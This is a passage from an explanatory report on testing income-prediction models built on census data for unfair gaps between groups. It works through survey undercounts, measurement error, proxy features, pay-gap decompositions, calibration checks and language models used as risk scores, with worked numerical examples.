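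Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, provide a newer test using pretrained tabular models. These are neural networks that have already trained on many other tables and can predict from a new table's labelled records without further training. The best known is TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables. If a shortage of records were limiting ordinary models, pretraining should help.

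The researchers' main measure is worst-group accuracy. They combine sex with the true label to get four groups: high-earning women, lower-earning women, high-earning men and lower-earning men. They do the same with race. Accuracy among high earners is the true positive rate, and accuracy among lower earners is one minus the false positive rate. The researchers take the lowest of the four accuracies for sex and the lowest for race, then average the two. This average doesn't identify the groups that did worst, although high earners from the lower-paid sex or race are the most likely candidates.

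| Tested in | Boosted trees, same state's records | TabPFN, same state's records | TabPFN, another state's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 59.0% | 59.9% | 59.1% (Michigan) |
| Massachusetts | 76.4% | 77.0% | 61.6% (Arizona) |
| Michigan | 62.8% | 63.5% | 71.9% (Massachusetts) |

With 24,000 to 36,000 training records per state, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point. On UCI Adult, TabPFN did worse than the trees, at 49.2% against 52.6%. These results are modest evidence that a shortage of records was not the main obstacle for these models.

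The last column shows why borrowed records can mislead. TabPFN did much better in Michigan with records from Massachusetts than with Michigan's own. Incomes are higher in Massachusetts, so a model using its records probably predicts "above" more often. It would then find more of Michigan's high earners but also wrongly place more lower earners above the threshold. Arizona's records had the opposite effect in Massachusetts. An analyst who saw only the Michigan result might credit the improvement to better data about the disadvantaged group, when it came mainly from the model predicting "above" more often.

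Kim and colleagues also adjust 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They estimate the groups by clustering similar people separately among high earners and lower earners, so they do not need to know anyone's sex or race. One version raised worst-group accuracy on UCI Adult from 49.2% to 67.9%, and the average worst-group accuracy for the three states from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, which had the highest worst-group accuracy of the three, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. The method adds no records, so the gains cannot come from ending a shortage. Much of the change probably comes from a new balance between missing high earners and wrongly predicting high incomes for lower earners.

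### People the survey reaches less often

Under-representation can begin in the survey. The American Community Survey completes interviews at about 1.98 million of the addresses it contacts each year. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (Ko, Ziani and colleagues, 2024) simulates a 1% sample of Nebraska in which each racial group receives interviews in proportion to its size. The error in estimated income was within the target for the whole population but was systematically larger for Native, Black and Asian people than for white people.

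Estimates for small groups are less precise mostly because fewer people were interviewed. The typical error of an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of interviews, so a group with one sixteenth as many interviews has four times the typical error if its incomes vary as much. The small group's base rate is therefore uncertain, and so is any gap an auditor calculates from it. Ko and colleagues propose setting an error limit for every group and then finding the cheapest mix of remote contacts and home visits that meets all the limits.

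A survey can also miss people. The Census Bureau checked the 2010 census, which was the starting point for population estimates in 2018, and found that the census had undercounted Black people by about 2% and overcounted white people by about 0.8%. For the 2020 census, the figures were 3.3% and 1.6%. Coverage is much worse in the Current Population Survey, which Cai and Baker estimate misses over 30% of young Black men.

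If the people missing from the survey earned the same as interviewed people with identical features, the undercount would only reduce the number of records, and the model would still learn the right pattern. If they earned less, or worked less regularly, the model would learn the wrong probabilities for their group. A learning curve cannot detect this, because every larger sample from the same survey leaves out the same kinds of people.

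Survey weights correct part of the problem. A record's weight is roughly the number of people it represents. Weights vary because the American Community Survey samples addresses in some small communities at higher rates than in large ones, and because some groups answer less often. Most benchmark studies ignore the weights and count every row once. Others give UCI Adult's weight column to the model as a feature, as if it described the person.

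Suppose a test set has 100 high earners from one group. Sixty of them each represent 80 people, and the model finds 45. The other 40 come from places where fewer people respond, so each represents 140 people, and the model finds 16. Counting rows, the true positive rate is 61%. With weights it is

(45 × 80 + 16 × 140) / (60 × 80 + 40 × 140) = 5,840 / 10,400 = 56%

Neither figure is wrong, but only the second estimates how well the model would perform for the group's high earners in the population. Choosing one over the other rarely changed the conclusion in Zhang and Chu's audits, but it can matter when a gap is close to a limit.

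Weighting makes estimates less precise. The squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights is a common approximation of how many equally weighted records would give the same precision. For these 100 people, it is about 93. Weighting also cannot make up for missing kinds of people whom the survey never reached.

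## Check what the features let the model see

Even with a sound label and plenty of records, a model can use only the features it is given. The same ten census features may predict income fairly well for one group and badly for another. An analyst can test for this by removing, adding and refining features, retraining the model each time. The gap in error rates is a poor way to judge the results on its own, because removing information often makes the gap smaller.

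### A gap that vanishes with the information

In the three-tier example, the model's only input is each worker's job tier. Suppose that column is missing from the file. Across the two groups of 1,000 people, 730 are high earners, so the best the model can do is give everyone a score of 36.5% and predict "below" for all.

| | With tier: A | With tier: B | Without tier: A | Without tier: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
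| True positive rate | 68% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 80% | 53% | 74% |
| Average score | 47% | 26% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Base rate | 47% | 26% | 47% | 26% |

The 37-point gap in true positive rates and the 30-point demographic parity gap are both gone. An auditor who looked only at gaps would prefer the second model, although it never identifies a high earner. Moving the cutoff to 30% would not help, because the model would then predict "above" for everyone and the gaps would still be zero.

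The problem shows in the lower rows of the table, where accuracy has fallen to that of always predicting "no" and the average score no longer matches either group's base rate. But checking calibration would not reveal the problem if the model also had each person's group as a feature, because it could then score everyone at their group's base rate.

### One job code, two ranges of pay

Usually a feature is present but describes one group less precisely than the other. Suppose 100 people in each group have the job code "manager". All of A's managers run departments in large firms, where 90% earn above the threshold. Half of B's managers have the same job, and the other half run small shops, where only 10% earn above the threshold. The model gives everyone with the code a 70% chance of earning above the threshold and predicts "above" for all of them. It is wrong about 10 people in A and 50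 in B.

Training a separate model for B would not help, because half of B's managers earn above the threshold and half do not, so any single prediction for everyone under the code is wrong for 50 of them. If the survey split the code into its two jobs, B's errors would fall to 10, the same as in A. Within each job, the two groups are equally likely to earn above the threshold, so 40 of B's 50 errors come from the coarse code.

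A random forest may have missed so many of UCI Adult's high-earning women managers partly because the dataset groups occupations into fourteen broad categories. Comparing places gives more direct evidence that pay can differ within one occupation code. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one income model on Californians and another on Puerto Ricans, giving most weight to kinds of people common in both places. They then looked for the groups on which the two models disagreed most. One was college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Women in this group with matching records had different chances of a high income depending on where they lived.

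The same paper found much less disagreement between demographic groups. The researchers trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race, tested it on the smallest, and compared its errors with those of the best model for the smallest group. In UCI Adult, these groups were white men and non-white women. The extra error was small on both UCI Adult and income data from the American Community Survey.

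This is evidence against education or occupation having a very different relationship with income in each group, but it doesn't show that the features are equally informative for both. In the manager example, a model trained only on A misclassifies 50 of B's managers, and so does the best model for B. The extra error is zero, even though the manager code is far less informative for B.

### Features measured with error

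Schooling, hours and occupation are also imperfect measures of what determines pay. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that such measurement errors can produce a gap between groups even when the errors are equally large for everyone, the data is unlimited and the true pattern is the same in both groups.

Suppose income depends on a true feature along a straight line, but the file contains that feature plus random error. Linear regression then learns a line that is too flat:

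learned slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

where *V* is the variance of the true feature across everybody and *N* is the variance of the error. The line is flatter because a very high recorded value is often a moderately high true value with a lucky error on top. The safest prediction lies closer to the overall average.

Their example has two groups with averages of 1 and 4, and the lower group is twice as large. In units of $10,000, these are average incomes of $10,000 and $40,000. The true slope is 1, *V* is 8/3 and *N* is 1, so the learned slope is 8/11. The average prediction is about $12,700 for the lower-income group and $34,500 for the higher-income group. The model overestimates the lower group's average income by about $2,700 and underestimates the higher group's by about $5,500. The error is twice as large for the higher-income group because that group is smaller, so the overall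 average is further from its own average.

Which group is harmed depends on how the predictions are used. A lender who relied on them would be too generous to the lower-income group on average. High earners in that group would still lose out, because the flat line lowers the predictions for everyone with a high true income. People whose true income is $40,000 get an average prediction of $34,500 in both groups.

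If the model knows the groups, it pulls its prediction for each person towards the average of their own group instead. The average error in each group then falls to zero, but people with the same true income get different predictions depending on their group. In this example, the model would predict about $16,000 for someone in the lower group with a true income of $25,000, and about $34,000 for someone in the higher group with the same income.

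Khani and Liang added random error to the features of three real datasets, on crime rates in US communities, law students' grades and secondary school pupils' grades. They also removed features one at a time. Where two groups had different averages, adding more error generally widened the gap in how far the model over- or underestimated them. The gap hardly changed for male and female law students, whose averages were similar. None of these datasets concerns income, but men's and women's average incomes differ, so census models probably have the same problem.

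Removing a feature is the extreme case of measuring it with error. As *N* grows without limit, the learned slope falls to zero and the model predicts the overall average for everyone, as it does in the three-tier example when the tier is removed.

Measurement error can also be larger in one group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same true pattern and the same distribution of the true feature, with a variance of 1, but the measurement error has a variance of 0.25 in A and 1 in B. One line fitted to both groups has a slope of 0.62 and an average squared prediction error of 0.24 for A and 0.53 for B. Separate lines would lower these prediction errors to 0.20 and 0.50. So separate models would remove very little of B's prediction error, and nearly all of the gap comes from the poorer measurement. Khani and Liang suggest measuring a feature more than once so that an analyst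 can estimate the size of the measurement error and correct the slope.

### The best accuracy under a fairness limit

Wang and colleagues divide gaps into two kinds. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data and determines the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach while keeping a gap below a limit. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices made in building the model. Wang and colleagues measure it by how far a real model falls below the ceiling.

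In the three-tier example, the model's only input is the tier, and there are few enough cases to calculate the ceiling by hand. The ceiling applies to the gaps in both true positive rates and false positive rates.

| Largest gap allowed | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 78.5% |
| 20 points | 73.4% |
| 10 points | 68.4% |
| 0 points | 63.5% |

If the two groups' error rates may differ by at most 10 points, the best rule predicts "above" for a random 49% of top-tier workers, a random 41% of middle-tier workers and nobody in the bottom tier. It meets the limit by ignoring much of the information in the tier. If the limit is zero, only a rule that treats all three tiers alike gives both groups the same error rates, and the most accurate such rule predicts "below" for everyone. Requiring equal error rates therefore produces the same useless model as deleting the tier.

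Real data have too many combinations of features for this calculation. Wang and colleagues instead describe a classifier by its error rates in each group and work out which sets of rates are achievable from the features alone. They use a 1950s result by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is at least as useful as another. Their algorithm finds the most accurate set of rates within the limit and checks whether the features could support it. If not, it adds the condition that the set violates most and tries again. Without Blackwell's conditions, the estimated ceiling was close to 100% at every limit, which made it uninformative.

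The best existing methods for reducing gaps come close to this ceiling on UCI Adult, whether they start from a near-perfect predictor or an ordinary random forest. The paper cites a survey that found nearly 400 such methods.

The case against inventing more methods for such datasets is persuasive, but "inherent in the data" is a misleading name for the gap that remains. The experiment used only sex, age, education, weekly hours, marital status and relationship. It left out the occupation column, and restoring it could raise the ceiling. The researchers also trained and tested on the same records, to remove sampling error from the comparison. This makes any combination of features that occurs only once look perfectly predictable, so the estimated ceiling is probably somewhat too high for new people.

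### Values missing more often for one group

Wang and colleagues used the same method to study missing values. UCI Adult has too few for this, so they erased each feature value with a probability of 10% for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women. They then filled every gap with the feature's most common value and recalculated the ceiling.

The ceiling fell as more of the women's values went missing, because women's incomes became harder to predict. Overall accuracy fell too, since the limit required the model to perform similarly for men. The best-known method for reducing gaps could still reduce them, but doing so lowered accuracy more and more. The paper plots these results but does not give the sizes of the drops in the text.

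Filling gaps with the most common value can also widen the difference in true positive rates between groups. In the three-tier example, suppose half of group B's job tiers are missing at random. The most common recorded tier is the bottom one, so 50 of B's top-tier workers appear to have bottom-tier jobs. The model then finds only 40 of B's 260 high earners, so B's true positive rate falls from 31% to 15% and the gap with group A grows from 37 to 53 percentage points.

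The false entries also distort the scores. The model now gives "bottom-tier" workers a score of 17%, but 10% of those in A and 20% of those in B are high earners. If the analyst had made "unknown" a separate tier, the predictions would be the same, but the scores would be correct: 10% for the bottom tier and 26% for the unknown tier. The analyst could also see in the file that the tier was unknown for 500 people in B and nobody in A, which would make the cause clear.

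### Features that stand in for race and sex

Deleting the race or sex column does not remove all information about race or sex, because other columns can reveal it. In UCI Adult, the relationship column contains "husband" and "wife", so a model without the sex column can still infer the sex of many married people. The California models in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* did not use race as an input, yet their demographic parity gaps between racial and ethnic groups were over 30 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls deleting the column, often termed "fairness through unawareness", naive for this reason.

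Some stand-ins are less obvious. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) describes a method that removes the features most closely tied to a protected characteristic, one at a time. On UCI Adult, the method identified weekly hours as a stand-in for sex and mainly country of origin as a stand-in for race. The paper recommends pushing the groups' rates of positive predictions towards equality, however much accuracy that loses, and recovering accuracy with other features.

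That advice is risky for diagnosis because a stand-in for group membership, such as weekly hours, can also be a good predictor of income. In the three-tier example, 80% of top-tier workers belong to group A, so job tier is a strong stand-in for group, but removing it produces the model that predicts "below" for everyone.

A better use of stand-ins is to find out which of them drive the differences in predictions. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, did this for race in ACSIncome, in three steps:

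1. They trained boosted trees on a third of the data.
2. For the people in another third, they calculated Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. They then trained a logistic regression to guess a person's racial group from these values alone.
3. They tested the guesses on the remaining third. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the model uses the features in the same way for both groups.

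Education was a strong marker of group membership, and weekly hours were a weaker one. This shows where the model's predictions diverge by race, but not whether the divergence is an error, because a true difference in schooling and a badly measured one would look the same.

The method can also detect differences that cancel out. Suppose education raises the average score by 10 points in group A and lowers it by 10 points in group B, while hours do the reverse. The average scores are equal, but in a simple additive model, removing hours would expose a 20-point difference. Mougan and colleagues found such cases in ACSIncome, where some pairs of racial groups had predictions that were hard to tell apart but Shapley values that were not.

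### Adding one missing feature

Leaving out a single feature can make a model less accurate on a different population. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a random forest on American Community Survey data to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, and deliberately left out education. The forest was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling.

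Their method divides such a drop into parts. One part arises because Maryland has more people who are hard to predict, or kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. The other arises because people with similar records have different outcomes in the two states. This second part was large, which suggests a missing feature. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

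In the other experiment, which had no built-in answer, Liu and colleagues trained income models on 20,000 Californians and tested them in Puerto Rico, where accuracy was about 10 points lower. The jobs where the two places differed usually require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected language was the cause. ACSIncome leaves out English ability, which the survey records. Adding it cut the drop to about 2 points for boosted trees and improved all 22 methods they tried. It did not noticeably improve predictions in South Dakota.

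Both experiments closed gaps in overall accuracy between places, but neither tested whether the added feature closes gaps between women and men or between racial groups. It could, but adding English ability could also widen the demographic parity gap, even while making predictions more accurate for every group, because English ability is a stand-in for ethnicity.

Changing the learning method was less useful. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 172 pairs of populations. The most common problem was that people with similar records had different outcomes, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

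### How to run the test

1. Keep the label, cutoff and test people the same throughout. Choose the model's settings afresh for each set of features, retrain several times and average the results. Ignore changes smaller than the variation between runs.
2. Remove one feature at a time. Then remove overlapping features together, because dropping only one may change nothing. UCI Adult, for example, records education twice, and its marital status and relationship columns largely repeat each other.
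3. Add features one at a time. For ACSIncome, state of residence is a natural first choice, and English ability another. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) suggests adding, in each round, the feature that most improves the ranking of people in the worse-served group. A data supplier can calculate this from averages, variances and covariances without handing over individual records.
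4. Refine the coarse features. Group ACSIncome's occupations into about fourteen broad categories, retrain, and compare the result with the detailed codes. If the detailed codes help one group much more than another, the broad ones were less informative for that group. Detailed codes also leave fewer records for each job, so repeat the learning curve if a group's errors rise.
5. Count the missing and filled-in values for each group. Give missing values their own category and test again.
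6. Repeat the most important comparisons with another type of model. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) treats leaving out features as one of nine design choices to vary, since a conclusion may depend on the others.

It helps to record each group's true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy and calibration for every version. The table gives these measures for four versions of the three-tier example. In the last version, a new feature identifies every high earner in the middle tier.

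| Features | True positive rate, A / B | Gap | False positive rate, A / B | Accuracy, A / B | Calibrated in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | 68% / 31% | 37 points | 15% / 3% | 77% / 80% | Yes |
| No tier | 0% / 0% | 0 points | 0% / 0% | 53% / 74% | No |
| Middle and top tiers merged | 94% / 77% | 17 points | 49% / 27% | 71% / 74% | No |
| Three tiers and a new feature | 94% / 77% | 17 points | 15% / 3% | 89% / 92% | Yes |

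The last two versions have the same true positive rates and 17-point gap. Merging the tiers produces these results by wrongly placing hundreds more lower earners above the threshold, and its 58% score for the merged tier is too low for group A and too high for group B. The new feature produces them by correcting mistakes about 240 people, without adding false positives.

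## Compare people who are alike on paper

An analyst can test directly whether a model's scores are right for similar people from different groups. Adding and removing features does not test this, though it shows how much a model could learn from better data. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of a high income to some women and some men with similar records. If 40% of those men but 30% of those women earn above the threshold, the score is too high for the women, and the lower base rate among women in general does not make it right. Comparisons like this come closest to separating a model's fault from real inequality, but a bad model can pass them, and they do not show how the inequality arose.

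### Cleary's definition of a biased test

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, many Americans asked whether college and employment tests discriminated against Black applicants. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, credit T. Anne Cleary with the first quantitative definition of test bias. Cleary fitted a single line that predicted students' college grades from their test scores. She called the test biased for a subgroup if the predictions were "consistently too high or too low for members of the subgroup", and thought the word "unfair" was most appropriate when they were too low.

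Cleary tried this on SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they earned.

With income in place of grades and a model in place of the line, her definition becomes a check of calibration within groups. Liu and colleagues, who proved the bound on calibration gaps, also trace this idea of fairness to Cleary. The check takes three steps:

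1. Score people who were not in the training data and sort them by score into ten bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, compare each group's average score with the share of that group who really earn above the threshold, and put a Wilson interval around the share.
3. Look for a consistent direction. If a group's real share is below its average score in nearly every bin, the model overpredicts for that group, even if chance could explain the difference in any single bin.

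Two objections to Cleary's definition still apply. Robert Thorndike pointed out in 1971 that it assumes the outcome is relevant, reliable and unbiased. If a model overpredicts a group's incomes, the model may lack a feature, but employers may also underpay the group, or the survey may understate its pay. Thorndike and others also objected that when groups have different base rates, a test can satisfy the definition and still make errors at different rates. The impossibility result later made this conflict exact.

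### Splitting a pay gap into explained and unexplained parts

Labour economists compare similar people to study pay itself. Their standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, divides a difference between two groups into a part associated with their different characteristics and a part that remains between people with the same characteristics. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published it separately in 1973, and the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa had published a similar method for death rates and other proportions in 1955 (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no and every characteristic is categorical.

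An income label and job tiers meet those conditions. In the three-tier example, groups A and B differed only in the jobs they held. Now suppose that B's workers in the middle and top tiers are also less likely to earn above the threshold than A's workers in the same tiers.

| Job tier | A: people | A: share earning above | B: people | B: share earning above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 300 | 10% | 600 | 10% |
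| Middle | 300 | 40% | 300 | 30% |
| Top | 400 | 80% | 100 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 47% | 1,000 | 21% |

The gap in base rates is 26 points. Kitagawa's formulas add up two products over the tiers:

explained = sum of (average of the two groups' shares earning above) × (A's share of people in the tier − B's share)

unexplained = sum of (average of the two groups' shares of people in the tier) × (A's share earning above − B's share)

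The explained part is 10% × (−30%) for the bottom tier, 35% × 0 for the middle and 70% × 30% for the top, which add up to 18 points. The unexplained part is 45% × 0 for the bottom tier, 30% × 10% for the middle and 25% × 20% for the top, which add up to 8 points. In the original version of the example, the whole 21-point gap in base rates is explained.

The split between the explained and unexplained parts depends on the standard chosen. With A's pay as the standard instead of the average, the explained part is 21 points and the unexplained part is 5. With B's pay, the figures are 15 and 11. An analyst who reports only one split should say which standard was used.

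The calculation needs only the proportions in the table, so it also works on published statistics when the individual records are confidential.

In a 1973 paper, Oaxaca used the unexplained part of the gap between men's and women's wages as an estimate of discrimination. This estimate may be too high if the data omit something that affects pay, such as experience or region. If employers discriminate in deciding who gets a top-tier job, that discrimination falls in the explained part, and the estimate misses it. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, defines the unexplained part more carefully, as the difference in how characteristics relate to the outcome plus the contribution of anything the data leave out.

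### The same comparison for a model's errors

Pfohl and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models. They distinguish covariate shift, where groups differ only in their features, as in the original three-tier example, from outcome shift, where the same features go with different chances of the outcome in different groups, as in the new version.

In the new version, a model without a group column learns the percentage of high earners in each tier for both groups combined: 10% for the bottom tier, 35% for the middle and 76% for the top. Only 60% of B's top-tier workers earn above the threshold, so the model overpredicts for them by 16 points. Its average score for B's workers is 24%, but 21% of them are high earners, and it underpredicts for A by 3 points. By Cleary's definition, it is biased for both groups.

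With a group column, the model would learn the right percentages for each group. Its predictions at a 50% cutoff would not change, because the top-tier workers in both groups would still be the only ones scoring above 50%. The true positive rates would stay at 68% for A and 29% for B. The scores would become accurate, but a worker from B would get a lower score than a worker from A in the same job. A lender in the United States could hardly use such a model, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race or sex.

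Training a model with the group column is still a useful experiment, even if nobody will use that model. If the groups differ only in their features, the column adds no information and the scores should not improve. In simulations with 50,000 training records for each setting, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding the column generally improved log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong scores, except where the groups differed only in features or where the features already revealed the group.

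True positive rates are a poor measure of model quality in this experiment. When the scores improved, the true positive rate often rose while the share of negative cases classified correctly fell, or the reverse. An analyst who looked only at true positive rates might wrongly conclude that adding race had made the model worse.

### The weighted comparison

With hundreds of occupations and many combinations of age, schooling and hours, few people have an exact match in the other group. Pfohl and colleagues instead reweight the whole test population until its features match those of one group:

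*T*ₐ = group *a*'s own result − *M*ₐ

*M*ₐ is the same measure for the whole test population, with each person weighted by the probability that someone with their features belongs to group *a*. If *T*ₐ is close to zero, the group's features account for the difference between its result and everyone else's.

To match group B's mix of jobs in the original example, each of the 900 bottom-tier workers gets a weight of 2/3, because 600 of them belong to B. The weights are 1/2 in the middle tier and 1/5 in the top tier. The 2,000 people then count as 600 in the bottom tier, 300 in the middle and 100 at the top. The weighted numbers of high earners in those tiers are 60, 120 and 80. The model finds only the 80 in the top tier, so the weighted true positive rate is 80/260, or 31%. B's rate is also 31%, so *T* is zero, and the different jobs account for the whole 37-point gap with group A.

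The next table compares the two versions of the example, using in each a model without a group column.

| Measure for group B | Only jobs differ: B / weighted population | *T* | Jobs and pay differ: B / weighted population | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% / 80% | 0 points | 81.0% / 81.1% | −0.1 points |
| True positive rate | 31% / 31% | 0 points | 28.6% / 31.5% | −3 points |
| Precision | 80% / 80% | 0 points | 60% / 76% | −16 points |

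Accuracy barely reflects the difference in pay. Compared with all workers in the same tier, the model makes fewer mistakes about B's middle-tier workers and more about B's top-tier workers, and the two differences nearly cancel. Pfohl and colleagues therefore calculate *T* for several measures, including log loss, AUC, precision and the true positive rate.

*T* also understates the difference between the two groups, because it compares B with a population that includes B. The real difference in precision is 20 points (80% for A and 60% for B), but B's *T* shows only 16 of them and A's shows the other 4.

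In the version above, no weight can exceed 1. Reweighting group B to look like the whole population can produce much larger weights. If B made up one in 500 workers in some occupation, each B worker there would get a weight of 500, and one unusual person could change the result. With real data, the weights have to be estimated, so Pfohl and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the features. They also took 10,000 random resamples of the test set to estimate how much chance affects *T*.

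### Holding the features, the label or the score fixed

The same weighting can hold a quantity other than the features fixed. The table shows which quantity to hold fixed in each situation so that *T* should be zero for the best possible predictor.

| How the groups differ | Model without a group column | Model with a group column |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their features | Features, or score | Features, or score |
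| In how many high earners they have, while high earners look alike in both groups and so do lower earners | Label | Score |
| In the chance of a high income for people with the same features | None of the three | Score |

Comparing true positive rates holds the label fixed, because it compares high earners in one group with high earners in the other. Pfohl and colleagues show that equal error rates are reasonable to expect if high earners have the same mix of schooling, jobs and ages in both groups, and the same is true of lower earners. Any model without a group column, good or bad, then has equal error rates. Census data are unlikely to meet this condition, because schooling and occupation mostly come before pay and affect it.

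Comparing groups at the same score is Cleary's check again. The best possible predictor with a group column passes it in every row, so if a model fails, its scores miss something about the group. The model may have learned badly, or it may lack the group column or a feature that carries the same information.

Holding the features fixed works only where the groups overlap. In UCI Adult, which has separate categories for husbands and wives, weighting the population to match women's features would compare wives almost entirely with other wives, so *T* would be near zero for them whatever the model did. An analyst studying sex should merge the two categories into "spouse" before calculating the weights. The separate categories also help explain why removing sex from Liu and colleagues' UCI Adult model barely changed its calibration.

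### Results on California census data

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to five years of American Community Survey records from California, with boosted trees as the model and six racial and ethnic groups:

| Group | People | Share earning above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% |
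| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% |

Adding race and ethnicity to the income model improved it only slightly. Differences in features accounted for a good part of the performance gaps between groups, and the scores were close to calibrated.

The researchers ran the same analysis on a second task from the survey, predicting which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. On this task, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, the features generally did not account for the differences in performance, and a model without race was miscalibrated for nearly every group. The contrast with income prediction shows that the method can detect a difference in the link between features and outcome when there is one, which a reader might otherwise doubt.

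The income result supports Ding and colleagues' view that unequal incomes cause most of the gap, at least in California and with these features. But who gets a high score can change noticeably even when accuracy barely improves. In the comparison of four model types on California data, giving boosted trees each person's race left accuracy unchanged but widened the demographic parity gap by about 5 points. Race evidently carried some information about income that the other features did not.

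The "Other" group, which combines American Indian and Alaska Native people with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, was the exception in the income task. The model without race was miscalibrated for this group. Adding a race column did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group had too few records for the shared model to fit it well.

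Liu and colleagues' mathematics shows how a small group can go wrong without affecting the overall figures. Their bound for a single group is

average calibration gap in the group ≤ 2 × √(excess error / group's share of the population)

"Other" makes up 0.94% of these records. An excess error of 0.0001 would limit the gap averaged over everyone to 4 points but still allow a gap of up to 21 points for "Other". A calibration check that covers only the largest groups can therefore miss a serious fault.

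The separate model made the scores for "Other" more reliable, but because it was trained on fewer than 9,000 people, it may also be worse at separating high earners from lower earners. Checking calibration alone would not reveal this.

### How a faulty model can pass

A model that predicts "below" for everyone passes the weighted comparison in the original three-tier example. It is 74% accurate for group B, and after weighting it is also 74% accurate for the whole population, so *T* is zero. The result correctly shows that B's jobs account for the model's accuracy, but not that the model is any good.

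This can also happen less visibly. Suppose a model scores every nurse too low and most nurses are women. Most of the errors then affect women, but male and female nurses get scores that are equally low, so comparing people with the same features shows no difference. Checking calibration within each group would probably catch this fault, because women's scores would be too low on average. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate errors due to poor fit from errors that even the best possible predictor would make.

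A model can pass the calibration check by giving everyone their group's average, and it can also be adjusted to pass. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* describes a procedure that sorts each sex's scores into 100 bins and replaces each score with the share of high earners in its bin. After this step and a further adjustment to the yes-or-no decisions, precision for men and women differed by an average of only about half a point in new data. Because binning works on poor scores as well as good ones, a model that has been through it will usually pass the check.

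Unrepresentative data can defeat the comparison even when the model is the best possible for those data. Pfohl and colleagues work out several cases:

- If the survey misses people because of their features or their group, the best possible predictor with a group column still gives correct scores for the whole population.
- If it misses high earners more often than lower earners, equally in every group, the scores are wrong but equally wrong for all groups, so two people with the same score still have the same real chance.
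- If it misses high earners more often in one group than in another, the scores are wrong by different amounts, and no check on the survey's own records can reveal it.

In one of their simulations, the data include 80% of the negative cases in both groups, but 50% of the positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. If the positive cases are high earners, a person with a true 50% chance of a high income would appear to have a 38% chance in the first group and a 24% chance in the second. A model trained on these records would learn those figures, and both would look accurate when tested on more records from the same survey.

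The example is relevant because surveys do miss people unevenly, as Bollinger and colleagues found when they compared non-response across earnings levels and races.

Sometimes the data doesn't include people's group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses ACSIncome data for California without the race column, with each person's group guessed from the other features. The guesses were accurate enough to guarantee that the model's calibration error for the true groups was at most about 0.21, which is a loose bound.

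### Language models as income predictors

Ordinary training on census records pushes a model's scores towards calibration. A language model that predicts income from a written description of a person has had no such training, so its calibration has to be tested separately.

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned each ACSIncome record into a short text that described the person in a bulleted list, and asked 17 language models whether the person's income was below or above $50,000. The score was the probability the model gave to "above" divided by the total probability it gave to the two answers, averaged over both orders of the answers. In a separate run, they asked each model to state the probability as a number. They tested the models on 160,000 people and trained two ordinary models on 1.5 million others for comparison.

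Their main measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the mean score and the real share of high earners across ten score ranges, so zero is perfect. All the language models in this table had extra training to follow instructions.

| Model | Calibration error, choice of two answers | Calibration error, stated probability | AUC, choice of two answers | Accuracy, choice of two answers |
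|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | 82% |

The language models ranked people better than logistic regression without training on any of the census records, but their probabilities were far off. The instruction-tuned versions mostly gave scores near 0 or 1 when they had to choose between two answers. Asking them for a number instead usually helped.

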